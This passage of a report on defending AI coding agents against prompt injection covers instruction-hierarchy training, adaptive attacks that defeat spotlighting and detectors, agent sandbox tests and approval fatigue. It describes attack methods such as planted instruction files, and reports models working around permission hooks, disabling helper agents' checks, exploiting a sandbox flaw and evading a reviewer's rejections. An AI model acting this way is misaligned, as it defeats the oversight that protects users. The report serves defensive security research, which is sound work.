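NVIDIA recommends pinning dependencies, which means specifying the exact version of each package that a project may install. The malicious Nx packages were online for about five hours, and a project pinned to an older version would not have installed them. Pinning also delays security fixes until someone changes the version number, and it does not help a developer who chooses a malicious package in the first place, such as one from the TrapDoor campaign.

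NVIDIA also advises companies to protect AGENTS.md with endpoint security tools, which monitor computers for signs of attack. These tools can store the hash of an approved file and raise an alarm if the file changes. But in NVIDIA's test, the malicious library created the file and Codex followed it within a single task, so a person would probably have seen the alarm too late. To stop that attack, the harness would have to refuse any instruction file without an approved hash, and someone would have to approve every legitimate edit.

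A check on a file's origin shows who published it, but this can mislead if the attacker uses a stolen account, as TeamPCP did. For skills, users often have to do even this check themselves. Li and colleagues report that the major community marketplaces require no security review, and that practitioners have little guidance beyond the vendor's advice to install skills only from trusted sources. In February 2026, a campaign compromised at least 1,184 skills in one marketplace. Another campaign, in July, reached more than 1.7 million installations before it was stopped.

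Skills also don't have to come with a binding list of the files and connections they need. Reviewers therefore cannot check a skill against such a list, and a company cannot easily tell whether its restrictions on the skill are tight enough.

### Training models to rank their instructions

If a planted instruction reaches the model, the model may still decline to follow it. Developers train for this with an instruction hierarchy, which follows the order of the role labels and puts tool output last. Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, define it mathematically. Let B₀ be the set of all possible responses and Cᵢ the set of responses that satisfy the instructions from source i, counting down from the highest rank. Then:

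- Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁ ∩ Cᵢ, if at least one response is in both sets
- Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁, otherwise

The model should therefore follow a lower-ranked instruction only if it is compatible with every instruction ranked above it. If the system message forbids sending files to outside servers and a README contains an instruction to upload one, the two conflict, and the model should ignore the README's instruction.

This rule only resolves conflicts between instructions. A planted step to install an extra package might not contradict anything the developer has written, so the rule alone gives the model no reason to reject it. The rule also doesn't help the model detect a forged instruction file. If the harness loads instruction files as system messages, a model trained to respect the hierarchy might follow a forgery even more faithfully.

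Guo and colleagues at OpenAI trained GPT-5-Mini on simple tasks such as keeping a PIN secret or avoiding a certain word. During training, another model kept writing new messages to make it break these rules, and a short program checked each answer. The training also included harmless requests that looked forbidden, so that the model would not learn to refuse everything. Without these requests, the model scored 61 per cent for helpfulness on a safety test, instead of 77.

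They then paid 127 people to attack the models, with bonuses for success, and let them revise each attack after seeing the response. Attacks succeeded in 36.2 per cent of assignments against the original model and 11.7 per cent against the trained model, even though people made more attempts against the trained one. Adding a second model to check the answers reduced this to 7.1 per cent. The training slightly worsened the model's performance in ordinary chat, where its win rate against an older OpenAI model fell from 71 to 66 per cent.

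These attacks tested rules like those used in training, not planted configuration. But the training also helped with prompt injection in agents. The share of attacks the model resisted rose from 44 to 100 per cent on an internal set of fixed attacks, but only from 88 to 91 per cent on CyberSecEval 2, a public test.

Other defences mark which text is trusted. Spotlighting uses markers to separate trusted from untrusted text and tells the model how to treat each. Prompt sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted text so that the model is less likely to overlook it. Both are inexpensive because they don't require retraining the model. However, they depend on the model following the markers or the repeated request, and attackers can look for wording that makes it ignore them.

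### Attackers who adapt

Many published defences looked nearly perfect because their developers had tested them only on fixed lists of known attacks. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other institutions tested 12 defences against attackers who could change their methods. In one method, a language model proposed variations of an attack, the researchers scored them, and the model used the scores to write better ones.

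Spotlighting and prompt sandwiching let as few as 1 per cent of fixed attacks succeed, but more than 95 per cent of adaptive ones. One successful attack presented the malicious action as a required step before the user's task. Repeating the user's request did not prevent this, because the model still appeared to be working on that request. Against MetaSecAlign, a model trained to resist known injections, the success rate rose from 2 per cent for fixed attacks to 96 per cent for adaptive ones.

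Separate detectors did little better. Of the four tested, three let attacks through more than 90 per cent of the time, and the fourth did so 71 per cent of the time. Combining several detectors did not prevent this, because the attacker could search for text that fooled all of them as well as the main model. Nasr and colleagues still consider detectors useful against careless attackers.

Their attackers had large computing budgets and could see how the defence responded, including a detector's confidence score. An attacker who plants a file may never see the victim's system, but can practise on a copy of the same product.

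Nasr and colleagues concluded that training on a fixed set of attacks does not generalise, and that training helps only if new attacks are generated against the model as it learns. OpenAI has adopted this approach. According to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), resistance to indirect injections from OpenAI's automated attacker rose from 96.23 per cent to 99.79 per cent with the new model. On a set of 1,810 attacks curated by the testing company Gray Swan, an attacker with 15 attempts per scenario would succeed 8.5 per cent of the time, down from 27 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol.

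Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 shows that the choice of test can change which model looks safer. On a similar Gray Swan benchmark, an attacker with 15 attempts had a 1.0 per cent chance of success against Fable 5.1, compared with 4.8 per cent against Claude Opus 5. Gray Swan then used an attacking program that it had trained on 40 coding scenarios against earlier Claude models. With 200 attempts at each scenario, the program succeeded in 9.26 per cent of attempts against Fable 5.1 and 2.68 per cent against Opus 5.

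Anthropic also ran the test with probes, which inspect tool results for planted instructions before the model acts on them. The probes cut the share of attempts that succeeded against Fable 5.1 from 9.26 to 2.05 per cent. The attacker still succeeded at least once in 18 of the 40 scenarios, down from 31. Anthropic says it deliberately made the test generous to the attacker, since real attackers usually don't know the exact situation and could be detected on any attempt.

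Large numbers of human attackers have also found weaknesses in every model they tried. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) reports on a public competition in which 464 people made 272,000 attempts against 13 models. Of these, 8,648 succeeded, or about 3 per cent. Success rates ranged from 0.5 per cent against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5 per cent against Gemini 2.5 Pro. Some strategies worked across several families of models, so an attacker would not always need a new one for each product.

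Defence is difficult partly because successful attacks no longer look like attacks. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) compares the most effective ones to social engineering, the practice of deceiving people into giving access or information. The Decoder's *OpenAI admits prompt injection may never be fully solved* reports that the company still expects to reduce the risk over time.

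Training a model to prioritise some instructions over others makes it less likely to comply with planted text. But the whole context still affects the model's output, so an attacker can keep looking for wording that works. A permission rule in the harness blocks a forbidden connection regardless of how the planted text is worded.

*Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) compared the two kinds of protection. Its automated attacker tried to extract secrets from models protected in nine different ways, using more than 20,000 attacks. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. A filter in ordinary software, which checked each response before the user received it, let no secrets through in 15,000 attacks. The task suited a filter because the secrets were known in advance, but no comparable list exists of all the harmful edits an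 agent might make to a program.

### Treating the model as an untrusted user

*Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026) argues that agent designers should assume the model will sometimes be deceived. Operating systems are already designed with this assumption about their users. A user may open a fraudulent email, but the kernel, the central part of the operating system, still prevents that user's programs from reading other users' files. In an agent, the model corresponds to the user and the harness to the kernel. Tools correspond to system calls, the requests through which a program asks the kernel to open a file or connect to a network. The harness should therefore check every request itself instead of trusting the model.

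The researchers tested this idea on OpenClaw and three similar agents, all general assistants that people can extend with skills and contact through messaging services. They did not test coding agents such as Claude Code, which they consider more tightly controlled. They installed each agent on a virtual machine, which they restored to the same state before every test. Separate monitoring software recorded what the agent did, so they did not have to rely on the agent's own account. They tried 16 attacks, some through a malicious skill and others through a message to the agent, and counted an attack as successful if it worked within three attempts.

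| Agent | Design | Successful attacks out of 16 | Did the agent change its configuration? | Did a skill overwrite its memory? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenClaw | Many features, no sandbox by default | 16 | Yes | Yes |
| IronClaw | Rewritten with security as a priority | 7 (4 did not apply) | Yes | Did not apply |
| Nanobot | Small codebase, sandbox switched on for the test | 7 (1 did not apply) | No | Yes |
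| NemoClaw | OpenClaw inside a restricted container | 11 | No | Yes |

NemoClaw puts a protective layer around an agent without changing the agent itself. Its configuration is part of a container image that the agent cannot alter, so the attack on its settings failed. But a malicious skill could still plant lasting text by overwriting the memory notes that the agent reads in later sessions. IronClaw also had a sandbox, but small mistakes in it left the configuration exposed.

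These tests used an open-weight Qwen model. When the researchers repeated them with GPT-5.5, only five of the 16 attacks on OpenClaw succeeded. The model therefore made a large difference for OpenClaw, the least protected agent, although the researchers did not adapt most of the attacks to GPT-5.5. On IronClaw, six of the seven attacks that had succeeded with Qwen still worked, including the one that changed its configuration. Pirch and colleagues conclude that the agent itself must provide the protection, because even the best model they tested did not stop every attack.

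### Locked settings, sandboxes and networks

A harness can forbid the agent to edit its own configuration or require a person's approval for each change. Either measure would interrupt an attack like the one on Codex in the Downloads folder, which depended on the agent adding a tool server to its settings. A complete ban is safer but less convenient, because people ask agents to install tools and update project instructions. The protection also has to cover other programs, because a rule that applies only to the agent's tool calls would not stop a malicious package from overwriting AGENTS.md directly. Read-only storage enforced by the operating system could stop it.

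An agent may also bypass its restrictions when nobody is attacking it. Anthropic's internal monitoring found rare cases in which Mythos 5.1, the same model as Fable 5.1 but with fewer safeguards, worked around broken permission hooks. In very rare cases, it started helper agents with permission checks disabled. Such behaviour appeared in fewer than 0.01 per cent of monitored responses, apparently as a way to finish the user's task.

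A sandbox limits the damage if the model follows planted text. It can restrict a command to one folder, hide passwords stored elsewhere and block network connections. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5.2 System Card* (2025) lists both sandboxing and training against prompt injection as protections for its coding model. The two complement each other, because a sandbox does not stop harmful changes inside the permitted folder. For example, NVIDIA's malicious library made Codex add a pause to a program even though Codex had no internet access.

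Sandboxes can also have flaws. During external testing, Mythos 5.1 exploited a flaw in its sandbox to read files beyond its test environment, an incident Anthropic rated low severity. Developers also have to loosen a sandbox whenever a task needs something outside it, such as a package from the internet or a database on another machine.

Network limits make it harder to steal data or download malware. The usual method is an allowlist, which permits connections only to named addresses. If an allowlist had let Claude Code send model requests only to Anthropic's real servers, Forever's attack could not have redirected them. But attackers can also send stolen data to addresses that developers need. The Nx malware published its victims' secrets on GitHub, which few software teams could block without disrupting their work.

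Pirch and colleagues found a similar gap. Of the four agents they tested, only NemoClaw prevented the model from fetching an arbitrary web page, but all four could be made to send unauthorised messages to other people. Controlling web access does not prevent a leak through a messaging account the agent is allowed to use. Pirch and colleagues therefore recommend applying the same limits to web pages, email, messages and commands.

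### Approval fatigue

Approval prompts work only if people read them. A person who has accepted many harmless requests may begin to accept new ones without reading them, a problem known as approval fatigue. If an agent makes 100 requests a day and one in 10,000 is malicious, a developer will see a malicious request about once every 100 working days, after approving roughly 10,000 harmless ones.

Pirch and colleagues expect approval fatigue to affect any permission system for agents, as it has on mobile phones, but they did not measure it. They recommend permissions that are specific, easy to understand and connected to something the user can observe. Asking less often also carries risks. According to Li and colleagues, once a user approves a skill, it can keep permission to read and write files, download code and open network connections without asking again. In December 2025 researchers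 used this lasting permission to run real ransomware through a skill.

AI companies have begun to let models handle some of the approvals. In Codex, a model called Auto-review checks certain commands that would run outside the sandbox. Claude Code's auto mode, which was the default by September 2026, combines the probes for planted text with a classifier that blocks potentially dangerous tool calls. Anthropic argues that an attack would have to defeat both parts independently, since one examines incoming text and the other outgoing actions. This is better than having two detectors read the same text, but the same planted explanation might still make a malicious command look reasonable to both. The AI Now Institute got a malicious program past the approving classifiers of both products.

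The agent also has to comply when its reviewer rejects a request. OpenAI tested what its models did after Auto-review rejected a request. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to get around the decision in 5 per cent of runs, usually by repeating a similar command, and in 0.3 per cent it exploited gaps in a badly configured reviewer. GPT-6 Astra did not try to get around the decision in any run.

Another way to reduce fatigue is to ask a person only about important actions. OpenAI's policy for its agents requires them to get the user's approval before actions such as making a purchase or sending certain messages. In simulated office tasks with ambiguous instructions, this policy cut harmful outcomes from 18.8 to 8.0 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol, but only from 3.4 to 3.0 per cent for Astra. These tests measured mistakes, not resistance to a deliberate attacker. The policy also depends on the model following it, so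 planted text could persuade the model not to ask. In tests of malicious skills, written policies forbidding an action had reduced successful attacks but not eliminated them.

### Malware analysis with a second detector

A model that analyses malware should treat the text in a file as evidence about the file. If a comment describes the program as harmless, the model can report the claim and check it against the code. If a script contains a request for help with a nuclear weapon, the request is suspicious, since there is no ordinary reason to put one in a script. Several models in Cohen's test reported planted text in this way.

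The harness can encourage this by requiring the model to cite specific code for every conclusion and not to accept comments as proof. It cannot guarantee that the model will comply, and it cannot stop a guardrail from blocking the answer.

A behavioural detector provides a second check that planted comments cannot influence, because it runs the file in a sandbox and watches for actions such as stealing passwords or contacting a suspicious server. Running the file takes more time and computing power than reading it, and malware can still evade the detector by waiting or by detecting the sandbox.

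Suppose that planted text misleads the model in 35 per cent of cases, the success rate of the best techniques in Fetterman's study, and that the behavioural detector misses 10 per cent of malware. If the two errors are independent and an alarm from either one blocks the file, malware gets through only when both fail:

0.35 × 0.10 = 0.035, or 3.5 per cent.

The result is much worse if the errors are related or if the surrounding software handles missing results badly. The additional figures in this table are also assumptions:

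| Situation | Calculation | Malware that gets through |
|---|---|---|
| The errors are independent | 0.35 × 0.10 | 3.5% |
| The detector misses 25% of the files that mislead the model | 0.35 × 0.25 | 8.75% |
| The detector gives no result for 20% of files, and the software treats them as clean | 0.35 × (0.20 + 0.80 × 0.10) | 9.8% |
| The detector checks only files that the model has flagged | At least 0.35 | At least 35% |

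The second row could describe skilled attackers who try to defeat both checks. Skynet's author, for example, included both text aimed at a model and code to detect a virtual machine. Even if the two checks' errors overlapped as much as possible, no more than 10 per cent of the malware would get through, because the detector would still catch the rest. The last row lacks this protection, because misleading the model is enough to keep a file from reaching the detector. A company might choose that arrangement because running every file is expensive.

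Letting either check block a file also increases false alarms. If the model wrongly flags 1 per cent of harmless files and the detector 0.5 per cent, together they will block about 1.5 per cent.

When the model refuses or returns nothing, the software should hold the file for further examination. It could first try a model with different guardrails, which would have worked for the file in Cohen's test, and send only the remaining cases to a person, to keep the review queue shorter.

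### Who is responsible for a trusted folder

Some attacks in this period succeeded after a user had told the agent to trust a folder. Vendors have often argued that a user who trusts a folder accepts the instructions in it. GitHub and Cursor placed the responsibility on users in their replies to Pillar Security, and OpenAI saw little added risk in NVIDIA's attack.

There is a good case for this view. Developers have always run build scripts and other code from projects they trust, and a malicious project could harm them even without an agent. Instruction files are useful because the agent follows them without asking about every line. The vendor cannot know whether an unusual instruction comes from an attacker or from a company with unusual procedures, but the user may know where the project came from. Forever's researchers also agree with the vendors about the attack through the Downloads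 folder.

Researchers who blame the default settings also have a strong case. Pirch and colleagues argue that a system should be secure by default, because ordinary users cannot be expected to have the expertise to choose stricter settings. A single decision to trust a folder also covers files the user has never seen. In the Downloads attack, a website could add instructions after the user had made that decision, so the user could not have checked them beforehand.

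Vendors can also change a default for everyone at once, whereas advice has to reach each user separately. They have sometimes done so after placing responsibility on users. GitHub, for example, added its warning about hidden text within two months of its reply to Pillar. *FMF Issue Brief on Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026), from the industry body Frontier Model Forum, calls the security of agents "a shared responsibility". That description is hard to dispute, but it leaves open who should act when a trusted folder changes.

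The vendors' argument is most convincing when a user has chosen a project and could have inspected its files, and much weaker when a file appears or changes later. A harness could ask the user again whenever a trusted folder contains a new or altered instruction file. The main objection is approval fatigue. On a busy shared project these files may change every day, and developers could soon be approving the changes without reading them.
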